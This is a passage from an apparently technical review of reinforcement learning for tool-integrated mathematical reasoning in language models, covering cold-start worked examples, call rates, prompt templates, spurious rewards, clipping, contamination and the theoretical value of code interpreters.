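Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, show how to separate the two. They trained two models to zoom into images and tested 21 checkpoints from each run with and without the tool. Most of the improvement remained without the tool. Training mainly taught the models to avoid being misled by the tool, and did little to help them solve questions they could not solve unaided.

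Running a program gives a model more new ability than zooming into a picture does, so the balance could be different in mathematics. The ZeroTIR controls suggest that code itself helps, though they compare two separately trained models. At 7 billion parameters, the PPO run with 20 calls averaged 31.0, and the run trained without a tool averaged 22.7. The experiment in which one model makes 1 to 16 calls is closer to the test that Ma and colleagues used, and its accuracy rose with the number of calls. But the experiment didn't include zero calls, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement a ZeroTIR model would keep without an interpreter.

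## From April 2025: worked examples first, then reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning straight from a base model could raise the call rate, but some runs got stuck at rates too low to learn from, and most others settled on a single call. About two weeks after ToRL appeared, Feng and colleagues at ByteDance posted ReTool, which begins with a cold start, in which the model copies worked examples that contain code. Reinforcement learning comes after that.

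Researchers still disagree about what worked examples contribute. Some think the examples give the model skills it would rarely find by trial and error, while others think they lock in habits that keep it from finding better ways to use the tool.

### Rewriting prose solutions so that they contain code

Feng and colleagues started with long prose solutions from public collections. Human experts and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, removed the invalid ones. A language model then rewrote each remaining solution, replacing hand calculation with a program and its output wherever code would be faster or more accurate. It had to keep the rest of the reasoning unchanged, including failed attempts.

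Feng and colleagues then used one filter to check that the tags around code and output were consistent, so that the training software could detect each call, and another to discard solutions with a wrong final answer. Neither filter ran the code, according to their description. They also instructed the rewriting model to supply the interpreter's output, so some outputs in the examples may be guesses.

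This method also determines where the calls occur, since the examples contain code where the original solution had a hand calculation. They rarely show a solution planned around a program from the start, such as a search through every candidate, because the original solver had no interpreter.

Feng and colleagues trained the main model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the examples for two passes, then applied PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

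### What each stage added

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning steps | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Examples with code | 0 | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Text examples, then reinforcement learning in text | 1,080 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Examples with code, then reinforcement learning with Python | 400 | 67.0 | 49.3 |

Training on the examples with code raised the model's AIME24 score as much as the whole text-only run did. Reinforcement learning with the interpreter then added 26 points in 400 steps. Scores are averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

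Feng and colleagues give no score for a model trained only on the text examples. The model learned from their examples to reason at length as well as to call Python, so the first 14 points may not all come from the code. They also did not try reinforcement learning with Python on the original model, so the table does not show that the cold start was necessary.

With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the examples raised AIME24 accuracy only from 10.0% to 14.7%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 46.0%, though the examples may have made that gain possible.

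### Does the trained model have a strategy for calling?

Feng and colleagues present the trained model as having learned when and how to call the tool. They base this on several measurements of its AIME responses during reinforcement learning:

- The share of responses containing code rose to about 98%.
- The average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.
- Programs grew to nearly five times as many lines.
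- Code began earlier in the response.
- The last program in a correct response ran without errors almost every time. In wrong responses, that share fell as training went on.

Using the interpreter strategically would mean calling it only where code helps. A call rate of 98% leaves almost no room for such a choice. One would expect an outcome reward to produce this rate if calls help even slightly.

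The other measurements may also have simpler explanations. Code can shorten a response by replacing a long calculation, as Feng and colleagues suggest. But the reward favors shorter responses even without a tool, because a response that reaches the 16,384-token limit before giving an answer receives −1.

The shift towards earlier calls is small. Feng and colleagues divide the position where code starts by the length of the response, and the plotted values lie roughly between 0.52 and 0.62. They do not say whether they use only the first program in a response or average over all of them. If they average, five evenly spaced programs would give a value near 0.5 no matter when the model made its first call.

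The falling success rate of code in wrong responses could reflect harder problems rather than a decline in the model's coding ability. As the model learns to solve the easier problems, a larger share of its wrong responses comes from the hardest ones, where working code is harder to write.

Feng and colleagues later added a more direct test, using Claude 4 Sonnet to assess whether each program in the AIME24 responses had helped to solve the problem. It classified 406 of 471 programs (86.2%) as helpful before reinforcement learning and 4,468 of 5,010 (89.2%) afterwards. Training therefore multiplied the number of programs by more than ten but barely changed the share classified as helpful, and the number classified as unhelpful rose from 65 to 542. If the counts cover all 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems, the average rose from about one program for every two responses to about five per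 response.

The model did learn to respond to errors. Feng and colleagues counted how often words such as "oops" or "wait" appeared between a failed program and the next one. These self-corrections peaked early in training, then became rarer as more programs worked the first time. The worked examples kept the failed attempts from the original prose, so the model had seen many solvers notice a mistake and start again, though the examples included no deliberate lessons in fixing code.

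### One model with five different starts

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) criticizes rewritten examples like ReTool's as stitched together. When a model with access to the tool writes the whole solution, the example also shows how the model plans a call and reacts to the output. On AIME, such examples were a better starting point for reinforcement learning than rewritten ones.

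Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) then questioned in *ASTER* whether either kind of example was better than none. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model that already reasons at length, five different starts before reinforcement learning.

| Start | Tool use during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No examples | Stays minimal |
| No examples; correct answers count only if the model used the tool | Rises, then often falls back to brief checks |
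| ReTool's examples | Rises, then drops; accuracy soon levels off |
| Whole solutions by a coding model, from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* | About four calls per response |
| 45,000 whole solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI | Stays high, with the best accuracy |

Training first on ReTool's examples or the coding model's gave no better results than using no examples. Most of those examples contain one or two tool calls, and only 0.1% of ReTool's contain more than ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on such examples learns to reason in prose and then run a quick check, a pattern they call interaction collapse.

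This is compatible with the original ReTool results because the starting models had very different abilities. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 26.7% of AIME24 before training, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 76.7% using text alone. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also solved 92% of ReTool's example problems in at least three of every four attempts. It had little mathematics to learn from the examples, so their pattern of tool calls mattered more.

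The five-way comparison varies the teacher and the amount of data as well as the number of calls. A second experiment better isolates the effect of the number of calls by dividing the 45,000 solutions according to how many they contain. The 4,000 with at least nine calls gave the best accuracy after reinforcement learning, followed by the full set, the 37,000 with at most five calls, and the 22,000 with at most one. The best set was also the smallest, so the amount of data cannot explain the result. But solutions with at least nine calls probably also come from harder problems, which may have helped.

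These examples initially lowered the model's accuracy on AIME25, from 72.7% in text to 54.6% with the tool, but they got the model to call the tool often enough for reinforcement learning to improve how it did so. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 85.0%.

The limit on tool calls during reinforcement learning also affected how the model used the tool. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies from the same examples, allowing one up to 10 calls per response and the other up to 50. When the test allowed 256 calls, the 50-call copy scored 83.0% and the 10-call copy 77.7%. When it allowed only two, the 50-call copy fell to 32.3% and the 10-call copy to 51.5%.

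### Teaching models that already reason at length

A strong model may almost never call a tool. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered Python to two Qwen3 reasoning models on BeyondAIME, a set of contest problems harder than AIME. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.07 calls per response, and the 30-billion-parameter model made practically none. Their accuracy was still 4 and 8 points lower, respectively, than without the tool, apparently because the changed prompt disrupted their reasoning.

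The case for a cold start is clearest at such low call rates, because almost every group of responses would contain no tool call and reinforcement learning would have very little tool use to learn from.

In the recipe that Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026, the choice of examples strongly affected how the trained model used the tool. They compared two teachers, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, which each solved 99.2% of AIME25. GPT-OSS called the tool on 99.7% of problems, in short programs that built on earlier ones. MiniMax called it on 66.4%, in programs more than twice as long. They trained one copy of the 4B model on 16,000 solutions from each teacher, and each copy picked up its teacher's style. The copy taught by GPT-OSS made 29.3 calls per response, while the copy taught by MiniMax made 1.2. The GPT-OSS copy was also more accurate, and its responses were a little over half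 as long.

Cheng and colleagues therefore used GPT-OSS as the teacher. They also selected problems that it solved much more often with the tool than without it. Using these problems instead of random ones raised the student's accuracy from 69.6% to 75.0% on HMMT25, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students, but only from 52.3% to 53.5% on BeyondAIME.

Training only on examples that used tools lowered the model's text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME from 54.3% to 34.1%. In one response, the model wrote Python although it had no interpreter, made up the output and reasoned from it as if it were real. It then repeated nearly identical lines more than 1,500 times until it reached its length limit. Adding text-only solutions to the training examples raised this accuracy to 49.0%.

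The amount of training on the examples also mattered. After one pass, the 30B model called the tool often but badly, and reinforcement learning from that point collapsed. Reinforcement learning worked when it started after eight passes. After 16 passes, the model scored higher before reinforcement learning than it had after eight, but training collapsed again. Cheng and colleagues attribute this second collapse to the model starting to copy incidental features of the teacher's solutions. A model's accuracy after the cold start therefore doesn't reliably predict how well reinforcement learning will go.

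For reinforcement learning itself, they used a reward for correct answers alone and 4,325 very hard problems, each in a version with the tool and a version without. On BeyondAIME, both models improved with and without Python:

| Model | Before, text only | Before, Python offered | After, text only | After, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 54.3 | 50.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| 30B | 65.9 | 58.0 | 71.0 | 82.5 |

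Between a quarter and a third of the total gain over the original text-only score remains without the interpreter, so most of the gain depends on the tool. With Python, the two models scored 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME25, leaving little room for improvement on that benchmark.

### A calculator and a habit of checking

In *Learning to Use Tools* (August 2026), Xu and Wang studied a simpler case. In the Countdown task, the model must combine three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The tool is a calculator, so it can check an expression but cannot search for one.

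They built their examples from existing solutions to the puzzle. When a solution contained an arithmetic error, they corrected the step, inserted a calculator call and had a model continue from there. When a solution was correct, they added a calculator call at the end to confirm it.

On 1,024 new puzzles, a model trained on worked examples that used a calculator reached 35.8% accuracy, compared with 26.4% for a model trained on examples without one. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the models reached 56.6% and 50.6%, respectively. The average number of calculator calls rose from below one per response to about one.

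Xu and Wang take this rise as a sign that reinforcement learning encourages useful calls, but in their own example the call did not help the model find the answer. Given the numbers 99, 11, 46 and 48 and a target of 44, the model found and checked (99 − 11) ÷ (48 − 46) in prose before confirming it with the calculator. Such calls may have become more common just because they accompany correct answers, the effect that Soubki and colleagues describe.

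With the calculator, the chance that at least one of 16 responses was correct (pass@16) was 73.7% after the examples and 74.0% after the 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The model became much more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve, but it solved hardly any new ones. A different training algorithm, DAPO, which discards groups of responses that are all right or all wrong, raised single-attempt accuracy to 66.0% but pass@16 only to 76.6%.

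Xu and Wang's GRPO run collapsed after about 30 steps, and so did its tool use. They attribute this to groups in which nearly all responses earned the same reward, because dividing by a very small standard deviation makes the updates noisy. That run used different sampling settings from the others, so it is weak evidence against GRPO in general.

### Reasoning before the call

In the PRIOR study of November 2026, the model trained on examples with four or more tool calls nearly stopped using tools during reinforcement learning. Looking for the cause, Hu and colleagues noticed that these examples contained much less reasoning before each call than the examples with fewer calls. They had made the sets about equal in total length, so more calls left less room for reasoning. The reasoning before each Python call averaged 991 tokens in the examples with one call and 134 in those with four or more.

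To test whether this mattered, they kept only the call-heavy examples with the most reasoning per call. This left 320 of the original 2,000, and the model went over them more often to keep the amount of training equal. Some of the 320 were examples without any call, which they kept in proportion. After identical reinforcement learning, accuracy across five sets of image questions was as follows:

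| Call-heavy examples used for the cold start | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.2 |
| 320 with the most reasoning per call | 69.8 |
| 320 at random | 66.7 |
| Random, matched for source, tool, number of calls and length | 68.4 |
| Selected for total reasoning instead of reasoning per call | 65.2 |

Much of the gain came from the mix of examples, since the matched random set produced more than half of it. The remaining 1.4 points are a small margin that another training run might change. Hu and colleagues tested the role of reasoning more directly by cutting about half of the reasoning before each call in a larger filtered set, leaving the questions, calls and outputs unchanged. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%, even though the model made twice as many training passes over the shortened examples.

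The filter did not consistently make the model call tools more. On chart questions, the call rate fell from 2.2% to 0.6%. But tool access lowered the original model's accuracy by 2.7 points and raised the filtered model's by 1.2. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol judge a sample of calls. By its judgments, the filtered model used Python's output correctly 71% of the time on one benchmark and 84% on another, compared with 42% and 59% for the original model. The filtered model's decisions to make a first call looked better on one benchmark and worse on the other. Reasoning before a call therefore seems to have helped the model more with using the tool well than with deciding when to call it.

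The model worked with images and could zoom in as well as run Python, so its exact scores are weak evidence about performance on contest mathematics. Two findings are more likely to carry over: the difference in reasoning per call, which was largest for Python, and the result on how the model used tool output, which was tested only for Python. A model can also compute the wrong quantity in a word problem, just as it can with a chart. No model in the study was trained on Python examples alone, so their separate effect on accuracy is unknown.

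### Why call-heavy examples worked in one study and failed in the other

Zhang and colleagues got their best results from examples with nine or more calls, while the model that Hu and colleagues trained on examples with four or more calls almost stopped using tools. Hu and colleagues point to the missing reasoning in their examples. Zhang and colleagues did not require examples to be equal in length, as Hu and colleagues did, so an example with many calls could still include more than a little reasoning around each.

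The formula for the call rate suggests another reason. A quarter of the original examples in the PRIOR study had no tool calls, and after the cold start the model still answered about half the questions without tools. It did much better without tools, and answered that way often enough for reinforcement learning to find the better option.

Every example in the ASTER set contained tool calls. Cheng and colleagues found that training only on such examples badly damages reasoning in text. If the same happened in ASTER, the model produced few text-only responses to compare with those that used the tool, and the text-only ones did poorly. That would partly explain why it kept calling the tool. Zhang and colleagues report no text-only score after the cold start, so this explanation remains untested.

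The argument that worked examples teach a model skills it lacks is strongest when the model rarely calls a tool or has never seen a workable method. *AdaReasoner* (2026), a study of image tools, reports that adding examples before reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 25 points on a spatial planning task and 20 points on jigsaw puzzles. It also suggests that reinforcement learning alone may be better for more open-ended tasks, which have no single correct procedure to copy.

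There is equally direct evidence that examples set a model's habits. Student models copied their teacher's number of tool calls, and in both the ASTER and PRIOR studies, differences in the number of calls persisted through reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which only ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Such examples can hardly have taught correct mathematics, so the model must have learned mainly from their form.

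Developers have tried to give models the competence that worked examples teach without the habits. The cold start for rStar2-Agent taught the call format but no reasoning, and Xue and colleagues trained SimpleTIR without worked examples. But a model that skips the cold start may still have learned to use tools during pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report from November, describes adding solutions with tool calls to the pretraining data, including some from the developer's own reinforcement learning runs. After the same cold start, a model pretrained with such data learned more steadily during reinforcement learning and reached a higher level than one pretrained without it. The comparison covers tool use in general, not just Python for mathematics.

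## Mid-2025: what the prompt template and the base model already supply

A model that skips the cold start still gets instructions from its prompt template, the fixed text around each problem, and still has behaviors it learned in pretraining. In 2025 researchers found that changing the template, or training on meaningless rewards, could produce most of the improvement that one popular base model got from training on correct rewards. This makes it harder to tell how much of a model's tool use comes from reinforcement learning.

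### Four ways to ask for code

ToRL's template is a one-sentence instruction to combine natural-language reasoning with programs. The model writes its code in Markdown blocks, which programmers use to set code apart from prose on web pages. A base model has been trained on many of these blocks, so it can start calling the interpreter without worked examples. The drawback is that a block written only as an illustration looks the same as a call.

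ReTool's dedicated tags let the software detect a call reliably, but the model has to learn them during the cold start.

rStar2-Agent, a model from Microsoft, calls Python through JSON, a text format for structured data. Each call names a function and lists its inputs, one of which is the program. This format suits a system with many tools, because the same software can read calls to all of them. But the program has to fit inside a quoted string, where line breaks and quotation marks need special codes, and one slip can make the call unreadable.

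SimpleTIR differs because Xue and colleagues did not use a chat template with base models. A chat template is a set of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Chat models expect these markers, but leaving them out keeps the prompt closer to ordinary text.

The template helps set the call rate at the start of training, so different prompts may partly explain why ToRL began with far more code than the AutoCode4Math run. The four projects also used different models, data and algorithms, so their results do not show which template works best.

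### The cost of an unfamiliar template

Asking a model to use a tool can greatly reduce its accuracy if it hasn't been trained to do so. Xue and colleagues tested the general Qwen2.5-7B base model before any reinforcement learning. It solved 51.9% of MATH500 without the tool setup and 18.0% with it. Cheng and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale in two strong reasoning models.

If training with the tool starts at 18.0%, the first 33.9 points of improvement only return the model to the 51.9% it could already score in text. A fair measure of what training added therefore uses the higher of the two scores as its baseline.

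Templates also have large effects when the model has no tool. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave untrained Qwen2.5-Math models the same problems in several forms and averaged the results over five benchmarks. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train a base model by reinforcement learning, describes a conversation and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The Qwen-Math template uses chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning with a boxed answer.

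| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| The problem alone | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

A 7B model solves 69% of the problems when the prompt contains nothing else. Adding a template leaves its mathematical ability intact, and its score probably drops because it fails to give a usable answer within the limit of 3,000 tokens.

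Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, so that a question without a template is the prompt format closest to their training data. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, answered more questions with a suitable template than without one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also notes that Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions well and check their own work. Base models therefore differ greatly in their starting abilities.

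Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning with three of these prompts. Given suitable training questions, all three runs reached an average of about 40%. The gains were about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with no template. A paper reporting only the R1 run could therefore make reinforcement learning seem far more effective than one reporting only the run with no template.

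The training questions mattered most when the template was a poor match for the base model. With the R1 template, the model scored lower when trained on a narrow set of questions. With the Qwen-Math template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, whose grade-school problems are much easier than the test problems. The model can hardly have learned competition mathematics from them, so training probably made it use what it already knew more reliably.

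### Rewards that ignore the answer

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues tested how much the reward contributes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1 or 0. The model had no code interpreter. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH500 with Qwen's default prompt.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH500, in points |
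|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers still favored mostly sound reasoning, because those answers came from the model itself and were often close to the right ones. This makes the result less strange, but the same explanation doesn't apply to rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about the response.

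Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points to 70.8%, close to the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same model without training or a template. Shao and colleagues also found that putting a paragraph of placeholder Latin before the problem raised accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%. Random rewards may therefore have done little more than recover the accuracy lost to the default prompt. Correct rewards raised accuracy to 78.5%, higher than any of these prompts did.

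The gains also depended on the model family. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or otherwise uninformative.

### Code that never runs

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code without being prompted to. It did this in 65.0% of its MATH500 responses, although it had no tool to run the code. It then made up the program's output and continued from there.

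The invented outputs are often right. For the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program and gave its output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct except for the last digit. It then converted this to the exact answer, 3√13.

Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. The paper also gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%. During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code rose to 95.6%. The share reached about 90% within 15 steps with the other uninformative rewards.

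To test whether the code caused the gains, Shao and colleagues made the models start every response with a sentence announcing that they would use Python. No training was involved:

| Model | Default prompt | Python opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |

Writing code without an interpreter helps the two mathematical Qwen models and badly hurts the other two. This fits the idea that training strengthened a useful habit that only some models have.

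The habit explains only part of the gain, though. The gain disappeared when Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, but the gain on MATH500 remained when they rewarded wrong answers under the same restriction. Penalizing repetitive text also improved the mathematical Qwen models, so these models have more than one weakness that almost any training can fix.

### Clipping as an explanation

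The formula for the call rate predicts no change under random rewards, because responses with and without code receive a reward of 1 equally often and the difference in their average reward is zero. Something else must have raised the share of responses with code.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the part of PPO and GRPO that limits how far an update can move the model. They use each batch of responses for eight successive updates. After the first update, the algorithm divides each token's new probability by its old one, and ignores any further push upwards if the ratio is above 1.2 or downwards if it is below 0.8.

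Suppose chance has moved a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.03, a ratio of 1.5, which is above the limit of 1.2. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the algorithm now ignores the upward pushes, so the token tends to fall back. A token that started at 0.85 can never reach the limit, because 1.2 times 0.85 is more than 1. Because the limit holds back only the less likely tokens, over many updates the model concentrates on what it already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing code.

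When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards brought no consistent gain, though some runs still improved a great deal. Two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also gave the model only an eighth as many updates, which might have been too few for a change to appear.

The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation.

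By then, Chen, Li and colleagues had challenged it in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In December 2025 they repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Some runs without clipping improved, and some with clipping got worse. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

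That last calculation is weaker evidence against clipping than it seems. Under random rewards, the large unclipped part points in a different direction each time and averages to zero, so a correction one-seventeenth its size could still matter if it always pointed the same way. The training runs are better evidence, but they used a different prompt from Shao and colleagues' runs, and this model is extremely sensitive to prompts.

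### Did the model already know the test?

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Training would then make the model better at recalling answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has seen MATH500. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. These figures come from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), as reported in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also describes training the model on newly generated calculation problems, where correct rewards brought steady progress, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding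 the opposite of the right answer quickly destroyed performance.

Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME are consistent with this. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' release, uninformative rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Contamination does not explain everything. Shao and colleagues report that the model stays accurate on familiar benchmark questions with changed numbers, which it could not do by simply recalling answers. The new calculation problems are also a different kind of problem from those in MATH500, as well as newer, so habits that help on one set may not help on the other.

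*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem surrounded the tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. According to the study, the instruction alone can bring out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce. The model has no stored answers to random-token questions, so training on them must change how it responds in general. That change could still make it easier for the model to recall answers during the test.

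### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to how strong the model is relative to its training problems. Random rewards improved a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, although ordinary Llama models had not benefited. Without clipping, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training broke down. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when they trained it on harder problems from past AIME contests.

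They support this by calculating how much useful signal random rewards destroy. If c of the G responses in a group are correct, the expected loss is c(G − c) ÷ G. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. They conclude that random rewards do less damage to stronger models.

But the formula gives the same 1.75 when only two responses are correct. More importantly, c(G − c) ÷ G is also the whole signal that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards lose all of it on average, however strong the model is. The calculation can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less during training, but not why it would rise.

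The Llama experiment does not rule out contamination either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the teacher of their Llama model show contamination on MATH500. They argue that contamination cannot be the cause because the 1.5B Qwen model, which is possibly contaminated, did not benefit, but a small model may have memorized less.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible. Contamination and the habit of writing code could both be sources of ability that the default prompt suppresses, and clipping or chance could move the model towards using them. A model without such sources would not gain from random changes.

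### What counts as learning to use a tool

Given these results, a growing share of responses with code cannot show on its own that a model has learned when the interpreter helps, though it is often cited as evidence of "emergent" tool use. ToRL's models, which started from the same Qwen2.5-Math base models, wrote code in 40% of responses at first and 80% later. Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows a similar rise when it is trained with random rewards and no tool.

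Correct rewards affect code use differently from random rewards, at least when nothing runs the code. After 150 steps, the model rewarded for correct answers used code on 237 of the 500 MATH500 problems, down from 325 before training, and scored 78.2%. The model trained on random rewards used code on 410 and scored 65.0%. With correct rewards, code use also rose at first, then fell as reasoning in text improved.

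Before training, the general model Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, but only 39.9% of those were right, compared with 61.5% of its responses in text. Training with correct rewards made code rarer, as the formula predicts when code lowers the chance of success. This may help explain the early dip in code use in the ZeroTIR runs, which started from the same family of general models. The comparison is imperfect because those runs had a working interpreter and a different prompt.

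Other evidence from ToRL is stronger. The share of its programs that ran without errors grew during training, and the model trained with the tool beat a control trained without it. Writing more code would not by itself produce either result. A run with the interpreter and random rewards is missing, and it would show how much of the change in tool use needs a correct reward.

Testing a second model family would also help. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, so findings about how tool use develops may partly reflect Qwen's pretraining data.

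### The case that tools add something new

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, there might be a limit to what it can achieve, however long the training. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that an interpreter removes this limit. They begin with a model's support, the set of responses it can produce with nonzero probability. According to an earlier theorem, training on outcome rewards can never add a response to the base model's support.

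Language models give nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so Lin and Xu use a more practical version, the empirical support, which contains only responses whose probability is at least a small threshold ε. According to their theorem, for some problems and some ε, a model with a tool has a strictly larger empirical support than the same model without it.

The proof has two steps. A model with a tool can always choose not to call it, so it can still write anything that the text model can. To show that it can also do more, Lin and Xu imagine a problem whose solution requires the output of a random oracle. This is an idealized function that assigns each input a random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. The model with the tool can look the string up. The text model has to guess it, and succeeds with probability 2^(−m):

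*probability in text = probability with the tool × 2^(−m)*

If the model with the tool writes the solution half the time and the string has 20 bits, the text-only model writes it about once in two million attempts. Choosing any threshold between these two probabilities is enough to prove the theorem.

The argument is sound for this case, but it applies equally to an untrained model that happens to make the right call, so it shows the value of the tool, not of reinforcement learning. A model may also be able to write a good solution but be unlikely to do so. When Xue and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B an interpreter, it gained access to new solutions, but its accuracy fell from 51.9% to 18.0%.

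The first step of the proof is similarly limited because it assumes that both systems contain the same language model. But training with a tool changes the model and can make good text solutions less likely, as Cheng and colleagues found when they trained only on examples with tool calls.

### Why the length of a solution matters

Mathematics problems rarely involve random oracles, and a text model could in principle work through any program step by step in prose. Lin and Xu therefore add an argument about token counts. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, and raising the ten million to a billion adds almost none. Doing the same checks in prose takes at least one token per number, far more than any model's limit.

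They call a strategy feasible if the model can carry it out in at least one response within its token limit. For any limit, some problem is large enough that a strategy such as checking every case is feasible with a program but not in prose.

This argument leaves out the token limit, as one of their own examples shows. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, with a and b different, and fits inside a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), both at most 100, for which this is possible. The model wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and printed 940, the right answer. At 20 tokens per pair, the same search in prose would take 200,000 tokens, but the limit in Lin and Xu's experiments was 16,384.

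But a short argument in text also works. A side as long as the radius spans 60 degrees of the circle. The sides together span nearly 60m degrees as b shrinks towards zero, and nearly 60n degrees as a shrinks towards zero. The total must be 360 degrees, and it passes through that value whenever one of m and n is below 6 and the other is above 6. There are 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 such pairs, and checking the remaining cases gives no others.

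The theorem is about strategies and doesn't predict how many benchmark problems a model will solve. Contest authors usually write problems that people can solve by hand, so a compact text solution tends to exist. The interpreter helps when the model would not find that solution, and only an experiment can show how often this happens.

### Up to 256 attempts

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter on 10,000 problems, then measured pass@k with up to 256 attempts per problem. At large k, pass@k roughly indicates what a model can solve at all. Omni-MATH-512 is their selection of 512 very hard olympiad-level problems.

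| Benchmark | Tool, k = 1 | Text, k = 1 | Tool, k = 16 | Text, k = 16 | Tool, k = 256 | Text, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 90.2 | 83.1 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME25 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 91.2 | 76.1 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3 | 35.9 | 72.3 | 55.7 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The tool model scores higher at every k. In earlier studies of text-only training, by contrast, the trained model scored higher at k = 1, but the untrained model often overtook it when both had many attempts.

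On AIME, the gaps at 256 attempts are only two and three problems. Omni-MATH-512 is more informative. The tool model solved 79 of its problems (15.4%) that the text model never solved, and failed on nine (1.8%) that the text model did solve. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of missing it in all 256.

The larger problem is that the compared models differ in both tool access and training. The tool model had gone through reinforcement learning, while the text model was the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu also trained a text model and show its accuracy during training, but they left it out of the pass@k comparison. The figures for problems gained and lost come from the same two models as that comparison, since the net gain of 70 problems matches the difference between the two pass@256 scores.

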